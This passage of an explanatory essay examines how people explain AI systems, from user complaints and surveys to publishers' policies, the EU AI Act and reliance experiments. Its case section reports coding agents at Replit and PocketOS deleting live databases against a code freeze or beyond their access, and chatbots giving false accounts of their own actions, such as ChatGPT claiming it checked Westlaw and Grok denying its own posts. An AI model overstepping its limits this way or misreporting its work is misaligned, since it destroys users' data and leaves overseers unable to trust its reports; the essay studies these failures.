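One user reported that the brevity instruction remained after Anthropic said it had removed it, and wrote a script to counteract it. The user said the script improved Claude's work, which InfoQ treats as confirmation that the instruction had done harm. This is weak evidence because it is one person's impression of one remedy, much like the reports that tipping works.

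Logs are better evidence than memory of whether a product's behaviour has changed, and roughly when. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code sessions, containing 234,760 uses of tools, and found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem before editing code to editing straight away, and that the depth of its reasoning had declined. These symptoms fit the causes that Anthropic named, although its account does not confirm everything in Laurenzo's report. Logs like these cannot show why the company changed a setting or how it routed requests between servers.

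Outsiders have only Anthropic's word on those points, and a company would rather admit to bugs than to secret cost-cutting. The 2026 account is somewhat more believable because Anthropic made the embarrassing admission that it had deliberately lowered the effort setting. The 2025 account contains nothing comparable about motives, so outsiders must take the denial of throttling almost entirely on trust.

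These two episodes also can't show how often such complaints are right. Anthropic investigated because the complaints persisted, and published its findings because it had found faults. It says the early reports in both cases were hard to tell apart from normal variation in user feedback, so some users were presumably complaining before anything had gone wrong. Measuring how often users are right would require a record of every wave of complaints, including those that ended without anyone finding a cause.

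## Cases in which people acted on a chatbot's account of itself

The programmers who complained about Claude Code judged it by its work. Other people have asked a system what it did or why, and then acted on its answer.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing a coding agent from Replit. A coding agent is a language model that can run commands as well as write text. On the ninth day, the agent deleted the live database of the application he was building, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and, according to SaaStr, had repeated the order eleven times in capital letters.

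Lemkin assumed that the agent knew what it had done and what Replit's product could do. He asked whether it had deleted the database without permission, and then why. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, the agent said it had, listed the instructions it had broken and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". It also told him that Replit's rollback feature, which returns a project to an earlier state, did not work on databases. In posts quoted by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said recovery was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database.

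The Stack noted that he seemed to believe this at first. He told his followers that he could not roll back, but then he tried the rollback and it worked. Replit's introductory documentation stated that a rollback reverses database changes.

The false claim also appeared in the press. Hackaday reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. Analytics India Magazine also reported that nobody could reverse the deletion, and cited "the AI's own logs" as confirmation. A log can record a deletion, but whether anyone can undo it depends on what backups exist.

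Lemkin later told Fortune (2025) that all AIs "lie" and that he would now challenge such an answer. To lie about the rollback, the agent would have had to know that it worked. According to SaaStr's own account, the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, so it more likely did not know. Replit gave it access afterwards. Challenging the agent might only have produced a different answer, whereas trying the rollback showed that it worked.

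The agent's explanation that it panicked was not much use either. According to SaaStr, the biggest problem was that development work and live customer data shared one database, and Replit responded by separating them. Lemkin's questions may also have shaped the agent's replies. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke argues that a model's earlier messages strongly influence its next one, so making it admit to mistakes pushes it towards writing as an incompetent assistant would. Goedecke doesn't test this on Replit's agent, but asking a question that already contains the accusation is a poor way to find out what happened.

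### Grok's reasons for its suspension

On 11 August 2025 the social network X briefly suspended the account of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs there. When the account returned, users asked Grok why it had been suspended, assuming it would know.

Grok gave users conflicting explanations for its suspension. It told one that xAI had removed some inappropriate posts, others that it had accused Israel and the United States of genocide in Gaza, and another that the suspension had never happened. Gizmodo (2025) collected these three answers, and Futurism's *Grok Me This* reported a fourth, that a glitch was to blame. Grok gave a fuller account to a reporter from the news agency AFP. It said that a July update had loosened its filters, that its blunt replies about Gaza had then triggered hate-speech flags, and that "Musk and xAI are censoring me".

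People repeated whichever answer they had seen. Mediaite used the Gaza explanation in the headline of *Elon Musk’s Chatbot Grok Says It Was Suspended*, while The Daily Beast's headline cited hate speech as the reason.

X gave no official reason for the suspension. AFP's *Chatbot Grok stirs confusion over suspension after Gaza claims* (2025) reports that Musk called it "just a dumb error" and wrote that Grok didn't know why it had happened. Musk had an interest in playing the matter down, so his statement doesn't establish the cause. Grok's denial was certainly false, because users had seen the suspension notice. One of its other answers may have been right, but readers couldn't tell which, and a user who asked only once would not have known that the answers conflicted.

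### Essays and court citations in 2023

One standard example is from May 2023, when an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce believed that ChatGPT could recognise its own writing. He pasted in each of his students' essays twice and asked whether ChatGPT had written it. He gave a zero to any essay for which the answer was yes both times, and withheld grades from students who were about to graduate. The university later said that nobody had failed or missed graduation because of this. It cleared several students, and one admitted using ChatGPT in the course. In the meantime, somebody had pasted in part of the instructor's own doctoral thesis and got the answer that a model like ChatGPT could have written that too.

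Asking ChatGPT twice whether it wrote an essay doesn't help if its answer has nothing to do with who wrote the essay. Suppose that 4 students in a class of 20 used ChatGPT, and that each time it is asked, it claims half of the essays at random. Asked once, it claims about ten essays, two by students who used it and eight by students who did not. Asked twice, it claims about five essays both times, one by a student who used it and four by students who did not. Either way, 80% of the accused students are innocent, the same share as in the whole class.

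The other case is *Mata v. Avianca*, which the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the first high-profile incident of its kind in the federal courts. A New York lawyer used ChatGPT for research because he took it for a "super search engine" (quoted in NexLaw, 2026). He asked whether one of the cases it had given him was real, and ChatGPT said yes. When he asked for its source, it replied that it had double-checked and found the case in the legal databases Westlaw and LexisNexis, though it had no access to either. The lawyer relied on these answers. The brief had cited seven cases that did not exist, and when the court asked to see the decisions, he and a colleague filed fake ones that ChatGPT had generated. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

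The lawyer had asked mostly about the law, but ChatGPT's reply about double-checking was a claim about what it had just done. Other users have held the same theory about other products. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that Michael Cohen, once Donald Trump's lawyer, told a court he had thought Google's Bard was a "super-charged search engine".

### Courts, newsrooms and companies in 2026

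By 2026, asking an AI to confirm a citation should have been a well-known mistake. But in an Oregon case that year, a lawyer named Ghiorso told the judges that his staff had asked Google whether the cases in a filing were real and was told they were. Gizmodo reports that the judges calculated a fine of $16,500, at $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each false quotation or statement of law, but capped it at $10,000. The staff had somewhat more reason for trust than the lawyer in *Mata*, because Google's AI answers can draw on search results, but the AI still confirmed the invented cases.

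Courts don't accept such assurances as an excuse. In *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C.* (Kevins, 2026), a New York judge quotes an earlier ruling: "It does not matter if [generative AI] told you so." Like the Texas instructor, the judge also faced the question of whether AI had written a text, because the lawyer denied having used it. The judge questioned the lawyer rather than a chatbot, looked at when her firm had acquired an AI research tool, and considered how badly the brief fitted the case. The poor fit is weak evidence of AI use, because the lawyer admitted copying from a brief in another case, and such a copy would fit badly whoever wrote it. The judge held that her conduct deserved a penalty whether or not she had used AI.

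In January 2026 many journalists treated Grok as a spokesman for xAI. People on X had been using it to make sexualised images of other people, including children, without their consent. One user told Grok to write "a heartfelt apology note", and it wrote one stating that xAI was reviewing the matter. Techdirt's *Journalistic Malpractice* (2026) recounts that another user asked for "a defiant non-apology" and got one. When a third asked whether it had made such images of minors, Grok answered that it had "reviewed recent interactions" and found isolated cases, according to The Daily Beast.

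News outlets then reported that xAI was fixing Grok. CP24's *Grok says safeguard lapses led to images of ‘minors in minimal clothing’* (2026) attributed to Grok a statement that improvements were under way. The Present Age's *Grok Can't Apologize. Grok Isn't Sentient* lists similar reports from CNBC and *Newsweek*. xAI itself replied to reporters' questions with "Legacy Media Lies". CBS News' *Grok chatbot allowed users to create digitally altered photos of minors* printed that reply beside Grok's statements.

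OECD's incident record *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) reports around 3 million such images between 29 December and 9 January, or about 250,000 a day, of which 23,000 probably depicted minors. It adds that restrictions came only after a public outcry. On 19 January, Bloomberg Government's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) described several weeks in which people routinely used Grok to make these images. People who read in the first days of January that the problem was being fixed had therefore learned nothing about xAI's plans.

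In April, PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental firms, had a case much like Replit's. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using the coding program Cursor with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 when the agent deleted the company's live database and the attached backups in nine seconds. Crane asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the safety rules it had violated. He published the reply as a confession in a post under the name lifeof_jer, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, and the press repeated the word. Jacobs wrote in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the model "later confessed".

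The confession was at least partly accurate. The deletion was real, and a record of the session could confirm the agent's statements that it had not read the cloud provider's documentation or checked what it was deleting. But Botcrawl points out that a model can write a clean explanation after the fact, and also reports that the agent had found an access token with wider powers than PocketOS expected. Restricting the token would do more to prevent another deletion than relying on the agent's apparent remorse. Crane's post also blamed failures at two suppliers.

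### What the systems could have known

The people in these cases shared the folk explanation that the system remembers what it did and can look into its own workings. This is a sensible theory about people, since an employee who deleted a database yesterday will usually remember doing it and know something about why.

A language model's weights don't change when it deletes a database or writes an essay, so it can report on such events only from text in its context or what its tools can fetch. In experiments, models' reports on their own internal activity have been unreliable.

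AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes a test of the folk explanation. In a new conversation, the author complained to ChatGPT about advice it had supposedly given on hiring a giraffe. ChatGPT had given no such advice and had no earlier conversation to consult, but it apologised anyway. If ChatGPT apologises whether or not an event took place, its apology is not evidence that the event happened.

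The systems in the reported cases had access to quite different things:

| Case | What the system could have used | What it had no way to look up |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | The commands it had run, while they remained in its context | The internal documentation on backups, which Replit had not given it |
| Grok's suspension | Users' messages and any public posts it retrieved | X's reason, unless somebody had supplied it |
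| Texas essays | The words of the essay | Other people's conversations with ChatGPT |
| *Mata v. Avianca* | The conversation, including its own invented citations | Westlaw and LexisNexis |
| Grok's apology | The user's request and the posts around it | What xAI's staff intended to do |
| PocketOS | The record of its actions in that session | Which internal computation had led to the deletion |

Several of the replies referred to checks that the system had probably not made. ChatGPT wrote that it had double-checked, and Grok that it had reviewed recent interactions. People take such phrases as reports because a colleague who used them would be either telling the truth or lying. A language model can write them just because they often come before similar answers.

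### When an agent can answer

Asking an agent what it did is sometimes reasonable. When an agent runs a command, the software usually adds the command and its result to the model's context. If the user asks a minute later which command deleted the files, the agent can read the answer there, much as it would read a document the user had pasted in. After a long session, the software may have shortened or removed the early part of the context. An agent that can open files may still find the command in a log, if the log exists and the agent checks it.

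Suppose a shop's website fails at ten in the morning, and the owner later asks an agent for the cause. The agent finds in the server's log that it deleted a settings file at 9:58, and it quotes the line, which the owner can check in the same log. If she restores the file and the website works again, she has good evidence that the deletion caused the failure. If she then asks why the agent deleted the file, the log may show that an earlier instruction told it to remove unused files, but not why the model counted this file as unused. An answer such as "I was careless" adds nothing that she can check.

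Documentation can similarly help with questions about what a product can do. If the agent had already had the access to documentation that Replit gave it after the incident, it might well have told Lemkin to use the rollback. A chatbot can also report its instructions accurately when they are in its context. In February 2025, users found that Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions that a company puts before every conversation, included a line telling it to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that an xAI engineer confirmed an employee had added the line, so Grok would have been right if it had quoted it.

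Users could check it because xAI left the prompt open to view. Three months later, when Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in unrelated conversations, it gave the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci the purported text of a change to its prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* advised readers not to trust this, since chatbots invent such things. xAI then blamed an unauthorised modification, so Grok's account was broadly right, although this does not confirm the wording.

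A record also helps only if the chatbot consults it. In July 2025 Grok called a screenshot of one of its own public posts a fake, and told a user that it doesn't respond in the first person as Elon Musk. Spitfire News' *Now Grok is lying about its own posts* included a screen recording showing that the post was real. Grok's reply described how it was supposed to behave but didn't establish what it had posted. Records can be incomplete, too. During the Claude Code bug of spring 2026, the program kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning, so an agent asked to explain an old edit would have had to work from what was left.

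### How far these cases can be trusted

Reporters write about these exchanges because something went wrong. If coding agents answered a thousand questions about recovering data and got 990 right, newspapers might cover two or three of the wrong answers and none of the right ones. The cases prove that agents can confidently give false answers, even when a company's data depends on them, but we can't tell from them how often this happens.

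The Daily Journal reported 806 known court cases worldwide by mid-January 2026 involving material that AI had invented or distorted. People without a lawyer brought or defended 430 of them. Nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI in the same period, so the count doesn't give a rate. It also doesn't separate people who asked a chatbot to confirm a citation from people who checked nothing.

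Much of the detail comes only from Lemkin and Crane, who told their own stories on X with screenshots they had chosen. Most outlets worked from those posts, so ten articles about Replit may all rest on one person's account. The court cases are better documented because judges could question the lawyers under threat of penalty, but a lawyer facing a fine has a reason to say that the chatbot misled him.

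## Surveys and policy documents: which explanations the public and institutions hold

Unlike reported cases, surveys can count the people who say they believe that a chatbot looks up its answers or remembers what it did. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed the data. Almost half (45%) chose "looking up the exact answer in a database", 28% chose guessing the next words from learned patterns, 21% chose following a script of prewritten replies, and 6% chose a person writing in the background. Regular users did no better, with 44% choosing the database and 27% choosing next-word guessing.

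The survey counted only word prediction as correct. That is right for a model on its own, but many products also search the web before they reply, so someone who has seen a chatbot list its sources has some reason to choose the database. They would still be wrong to think that the exact answer was already stored somewhere, because a chatbot that has searched still composes its reply token by token and can misreport the page it found. Mishra worries that people who think chatbots look up their answers will trust the replies too much. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

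Survey results also depend on the form of the question. In *AI Misconception and Adoption Among Indonesian K-12 Teachers* (2026), 132 teachers described in their own words what ChatGPT does. Only 21.5% said it mainly searches the internet or a database. Most gave vague answers that restated the question, such as saying that it sends the answer back to the user. A multiple-choice survey would have recorded a definite theory for these teachers, which they may not have had.

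People's confidence that they understand AI is growing faster than their scores on tests of that knowledge. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults in July and August 2026, in which 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. Respondents judged 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate and got 48% right on average, where random guessing would give 50%. Among people who used AI every day, 82% said they understood the basics, but they averaged 49%. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the report, thinks use raises confidence much faster than knowledge. The results for daily users fit that idea, but people who already feel confident may also be more likely to use AI every day.

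### Where lay theories come from

Participants in Li and colleagues' focus groups based their explanations of chatbots on how they interpreted terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", on their own conversations with chatbots, and on comparisons with familiar objects. They had explanations for where a chatbot gets its knowledge, what it is like and what they could expect from it. These explanations shaped how they used chatbots.

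Working at a technology company doesn't necessarily prevent confusion about AI models. Lin cites research by Brachman and colleagues as evidence that users confuse generating text with searching for it. *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind* (Sousa, 2025) reports that the 24 participants in that research came from a large international technology company. A study this small can show that the confusion exists there, but not how common it is.

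Lin also cites evidence that users misunderstand what the different layers of a chatbot's memory store and reuse, as the man with the walnut allergy did. There is less research on how people understand these memory features. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 users for this reason in *Understanding Users’ Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM’s RAG-based Memory*. In *Users' Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people about chatbots that connect to other services and identified four mental models. Users with simpler models had more trust and fewer concerns. This may be because simpler models leave out some of the places where a user's data can go.

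### Metaphors for AI, from calculators to gods

*From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of lay explanations. Researchers recruited about 1,000 Americans in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, and the samples closely matched the national population in gender, ethnicity, education and age. The researchers asked participants to come up with the best metaphor for how they thought AI works, and told them that accuracy was not the point. Software and then the researchers sorted the 11,790 usable metaphors into 20 groups.

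Participants compared AI to many different things, most often a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) or a robot (8%). Smaller groups chose a library, a genie, a child or a distorted mirror. About 1% chose a god, and 0.5% a thief. These comparisons suggest quite different behaviour, since a calculator gives the same correct answer every time, while one participant warned that an assistant is "not always perfect".

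To measure how human-like each metaphor was, Cheng and colleagues replaced the word for AI with a blank and had a language model estimate which pronoun belonged there. The score is

*A* = log[(*P*(he) + *P*(she)) / *P*(it)].

If the model gives "he" and "she" a combined probability of 0.6 and "it" 0.2, the ratio is 3 and the score is positive, so the metaphor counts as human-like. "AI is a teacher" gets a positive score because "he is a teacher" is much more likely than "it is a teacher", but someone who calls AI a teacher may mean only that it has a lot of answers.

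Over the period, human-likeness rose by 34% and warmth by 41%, while competence fell by 8%. The researchers measured warmth by comparing the metaphors with lists of warm and cold words. People became more likely to compare AI to a teacher, friend or assistant and less likely to compare it to a computer or search engine. The researchers surveyed new people each month, so the figures describe a change in the public as a whole, not in individuals.

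People's metaphors also helped a little in predicting how much they trusted AI. Demographic details, the month and how often people used AI accounted for 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 metaphors raised this to 15%, and adding scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence raised it to 21%, leaving most of the variation unexplained. According to the abstract, the metaphors and these scores "strongly predict" trust, but the 21% given there includes the 12% explained without them.

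People who use more human-like metaphors for AI don't always trust it more. Older people and people of colour tended to use more of these metaphors and to trust AI more. Women and non-binary people also used more of them than men, but trusted AI less. People can compare AI to a kind of person they dislike, as those who called it a thief presumably did.

### Explaining odd and manipulative replies

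*How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) describes research by Rapp and colleagues on how people explain a chatbot's nonsensical replies. Users with a computing background or a lot of experience treated such a reply as an error and carried on. Novices thought the model had chosen to give it, which unsettled them and made them afraid of AI in general.

Manipulative replies are harder to recognise because they can look like good service. In *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), Shi, Xiao and colleagues showed 34 people eleven situations, each with a manipulative reply and a neutral one. Participants readily objected when a chatbot claimed authority it did not have, pried into private matters, sounded overconfident or agreed with the user without good reason. They often missed flattery, politeness and long-windedness, or accepted them as normal chatbot behaviour, especially when concentrating on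 a task or doubting their own judgement. The neutral replies probably made the manipulation easier to spot than it would be in ordinary use.

Most people who considered a reply deceptive resisted it, but a smaller group accepted or even preferred some deceptive replies as comforting, convenient or entertaining. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, similarly found that users became more cautious after meeting deceptive information, but trusted the technology more when they saw advantages in using it.

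Participants in Shi and colleagues' study disagreed about who was to blame for flattery by the model. Some named the company and its developers, others the model or the user, and many thought responsibility was shared or unclear. Someone who blames the company might switch to another product, while someone who blames themselves might only reword the prompt. Users can't tell from the conversation who is responsible, because the same flattery could come from a decision to keep people chatting or from an unplanned effect of training.

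### Whether a stated belief affects what people do

A survey answer shows what someone said about AI, but not whether the belief influenced their decisions. A woman who says that chatbots look up their answers may still check every medicine dose because her pharmacist told her to. Someone else may know that chatbots predict words, yet paste a reply into a report without checking it because the report is due in ten minutes. Trust can also influence how people describe AI, since a person who already trusts a chatbot may be more inclined to call it a friend.

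Experiments can test the link more directly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave people seven or eight pages to read about language models or recommendation systems. Half read a version with human-like wording, such as "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the rest read the same content in more mechanical terms. The researchers compared readers' opinions before and after on questions such as who is responsible for harm and whether AI will replace doctors.

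The wording made little or no difference. People who read articles about catastrophic risks from AI did change their views substantially, so the experiment could detect a change. The final sample had 815 people across all conditions. Hou and colleagues point out that one reading session cannot rule out effects that build up over years. Still, the result weakens the common argument that writers mislead the public each time they write that a model "thinks".

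A person's theory of how a system works can matter more while they are using it. *Understanding the Role of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2025) reports that people using a dialogue system to find information had conflicting ideas about how it worked, and that how valid those ideas were directly affected their success. People did better when the researchers adapted the system's behaviour to fit their ideas, so designers can sometimes reduce the harm from a wrong explanation without correcting it.

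People who call themselves experts can also hold different political opinions from people who do well on knowledge tests. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI, found that Americans with high scores on a knowledge test wanted heavier regulation. Those who said they were experts, used AI often or worked in technology had views closer to those of low scorers. The institute calls the high scorers' attitude "healthy skepticism", which suits its own position. Education or political outlook could also explain some of the difference.

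### How much people value an explanation

If people often explain AI wrongly, they might want better explanations from the systems themselves. In *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*, Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) studied this in seven surveys and experiments with 2,475 people who were not AI experts. They described an explainable AI as one whose decisions people can understand in non-technical terms.

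In the first study, 170 people rated the importance of explanations for 20 uses of AI, from 1 (not at all important) to 5 (extremely important). The median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs. Ratings did not differ significantly between AI that made the decision and AI that only advised a person. Samples representative of the United States and Britain gave average ratings of 3.70 and 3.68. In a further experiment, people wanted explanations more when a decision had serious consequences or when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines during a shortage.

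In two studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they preferred accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high, even though they had most wanted explanations in those cases.

The preference for accuracy was weaker than the paper's title may suggest. The average position was only about a quarter of a standard deviation from the middle, which is surprising because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is useless. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that the instructions may have made accuracy more attractive by describing it as making fewer mistakes. Participants were also rating explanations they had never seen. Chromik's participants, who did see some, felt better informed but still predicted the model poorly.

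Nussberger and colleagues warn that choosing accuracy without understanding creates what the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain calls "intellectual debt". A doctor can prescribe an effective drug without knowing how it works, but may then fail to foresee a dangerous interaction with another drug.

Institutions can also offer the public folk explanations. When a system for allocating Covid-19 vaccines placed administrators ahead of frontline health workers, the officials responsible blamed a "very complex algorithm". It was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand. The idea that algorithms are too complicated to understand was false in this case, and it protected the people who had chosen the rules.

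### Six misconceptions and the truth in each

Lin describes six misconceptions that recur among researchers, journalists, users and institutions. Each contains some truth:

| Folk explanation | What is true in it | Mistake it leads to |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete, or a stochastic parrot | Training rewards predicting the next token | Dismissing what a system can do with tools and further training |
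| It gives the average of the internet | The model learns patterns that are common in its training text | Assuming that bland replies are unavoidable |
| It just memorises its training data | Models sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Treating every reply as a copy |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, but products may store notes | Trusting it to have learned something, or ignoring what it has stored |
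| Safety training is a filter over a neutral model | Some products do have separate filters | Expecting to remove the training without other effects |
| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Crediting it with beliefs and rights, or dismissing its abilities |

Dismissive explanations of AI models lead people to expect too little of them. Lin cites a 2024 trial in which GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than doctors using conventional resources. Doctors with access to GPT-4 scored only two points higher than that group, which was not a significant difference. Someone who thought of GPT-4 as autocomplete would have had little reason to expect it to score so well alone, though the trial doesn't show that the doctors dismissed its advice because they held this view.

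Describing AI models as if they were people can lead others to hold the wrong party responsible. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, an airline's chatbot had misinformed a customer, and the tribunal rejected the suggestion that the chatbot could be responsible separately from the airline. Otherwise, the customer would have had a claim against software, which has no money to pay compensation.

Some of the six explanations are better at predicting what models do than at explaining why. Lin is right that a model can produce unusual text if people change the settings or select from many attempts. But Lin also cites an experiment in which stories written with a model's help were more alike than other stories, though readers rated them individually as more creative. A teacher who expects similar essays from a class using the same chatbot may well be right, even if her reason, that the model averages the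 internet, is wrong.

The filter explanation is also more accurate than the table suggests. Independent groups altered the weights of DeepSeek-R1 so that it answered politically sensitive questions, and reported that it largely kept its scores on other tests. Lin takes this to mean that the censorship was partly editable but never a detachable layer. That distinction may matter little to someone who only wants the refusals to stop.

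### Two sentences from publishers' policies

Lin then looks for these misconceptions in publishers' rules on AI. The Association for Psychological Science (APS) warns that language models can write text that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible". Lin thinks the APS is treating fluency as the opposite of scientific reliability and encouraging authors to see the models as mere text generators. In Lin's view, authors should ask which prompts and tools produced the text and how it was checked against primary sources.

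The sentence is easier to defend than Lin allows, because it describes only what a model *can* do. Suppose a chatbot writes that a 2019 trial found caffeine doubles reading speed, and no such trial exists. The warning is about this kind of well-written but false claim, and an author who heeds the warning will look for the trial, as Lin recommends. The sentence would mislead only if an editor concluded from it that every system is equally unreliable. Lin cites PaperQA2, which retrieves and reads full papers and reached 85.2% precision on questions about scientific literature, compared with 73.8% for experts with doctorates.

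The American Psychological Association (APA), to take another example, warns that "the organization which runs the generative AI will likely have access" to whatever people enter. Lin objects that this treats different kinds of storage as a single risk. Whether the objection applies depends on how a peer reviewer handles a confidential manuscript. If the reviewer pastes it into a free chatbot, the APA's warning fits. If the reviewer uses a service under a university contract that requires the provider to delete all text at once, the risk depends on the contract and on whether the provider keeps to it. If the reviewer runs a downloaded model on a laptop without an internet connection, no outside organisation receives the text.

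The warning is wrong only about the third reviewer, and the word "likely" allows for that case. This error is also safer than the opposite one, because too much caution loses a reviewer some convenience, while too little may expose another researcher's unpublished work. Lin would have people ask where the data is stored, who can see it and for how long. Those are better questions for an institution choosing a service, but many reviewers could not answer them, and a simple warning helps them more.

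Lin's criticism is strongest against the flat claim, in a sentence SAGE and APS share, that these systems are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin cites AlphaEvolve, a system built around language models, which matched the best-known solutions to most of 67 mathematical problems and improved on several. People can dispute whether that is human creativity, but a publisher's rule should not depend on the answer. Publishers don't need the claim to justify asking authors to disclose their use of AI and check the results.

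Lin selected these sentences to illustrate the misconceptions and did not measure whether they changed anyone's behaviour. A study that Lin cites suggests the policies may have had little effect. About 70% of the journals it covered had adopted AI policies, but AI-assisted writing kept increasing, with no detectable difference between journals with policies and those without. Authors may not have read the policies closely enough to be misled by the wording.

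### What European law expects of explanations

Legislators have also made assumptions about what people can do with an explanation. European Union law already gave people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in some automated decisions. Nussberger and colleagues mention this right as one reason for the interest in explainable AI. The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that employers use to choose staff or banks use to assess borrowers.

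Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design a high-risk system so that the people overseeing it can understand its relevant abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. The design must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

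These provisions ask mainly for predictive understanding. A recruiter who oversees a system for ranking applicants has to notice when it is likely to be wrong, but doesn't have to know what its weights do. The Act sets no minimum share of errors she must catch. An employer could train her, warn her about automation bias and record that she approved each ranking, without finding out whether she ever corrected a bad one.

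Under Article 86, a person can ask an organisation to explain a decision it based on the output of certain high-risk systems. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

The oversight duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems in uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The right to an explanation depends on the same high-risk classification, so it will probably have little practical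 effect before December 2027.

Suppose a bank refuses a woman a loan and tells her that a model's risk score weighed heavily, mainly because she had been in her job for only three months. This may be a clear and accurate account of the main elements of the decision, and she could use it to contest the refusal if the bank had her starting date wrong. But neither this explanation nor the Shapley values for a single applicant would show whether she would get the loan after a year in the job.

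## Experiments on reducing misplaced confidence

The EU's AI Act requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias but doesn't specify how. Researchers have tested several methods on ordinary users, such as adding links and warnings or teaching people how the models work. The better trials measure what people do with right and wrong answers, as well as how much trust they report.

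### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 Americans eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", a chatbot the researchers had invented. Four of the eight answers were right. Each answer came with an explanation, three links to sources, both or neither. Participants could open the links but had agreed not to search the web.

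| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

People accepted so many wrong answers partly because of the choice of questions. The researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the pilot participants had answered correctly, so the wrong answer usually sounded more likely.

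Explanations made people accept both right and wrong answers more often. The increase was larger for right answers, but the paper does not report that difference as significant. Sources raised acceptance of right answers and lowered acceptance of wrong ones. When people saw both sources and an explanation, they accepted wrong answers almost as often as when they saw neither.

Most participants, 189 of the 308, never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but opened none. People who opened links also spent about twice as long on the question. Careful people may open more links, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links in this experiment also led to real and mostly accurate pages, which a chatbot's links do not always do. In a fact-checking experiment reported in *Show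 me the evidence* (Warren, 2026), people similarly looked at the underlying evidence less often when they had a written explanation, though they turned to the evidence when the explanation seemed flawed.

Some of Theta's explanations contained contradictions. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% when it was consistent. Only three questions had a contradictory explanation, so something else about those questions could have caused the difference. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, ruled this out by deliberately adding contradictions to both right and wrong answers, and acceptance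 fell from 85% to 62%.

The best display depends on how often the chatbot is right. At the acceptance rates in the table, sources alone would lead to more correct decisions than sources with an explanation only if the chatbot was right less than about 57% of the time. If it was right 90% of the time, people would get 69% of questions right with sources alone and 74% with both, compared with 90% if they accepted every answer.

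### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

In the psychology experiments, people became less sure of their understanding once they had to write it out. Designers can use a similar idea, called cognitive forcing, by making people think about a problem before they see the AI's suggestion.

In the standard early test, *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and reasons at once. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before seeing the suggestion. These three forcing designs did about equally well.

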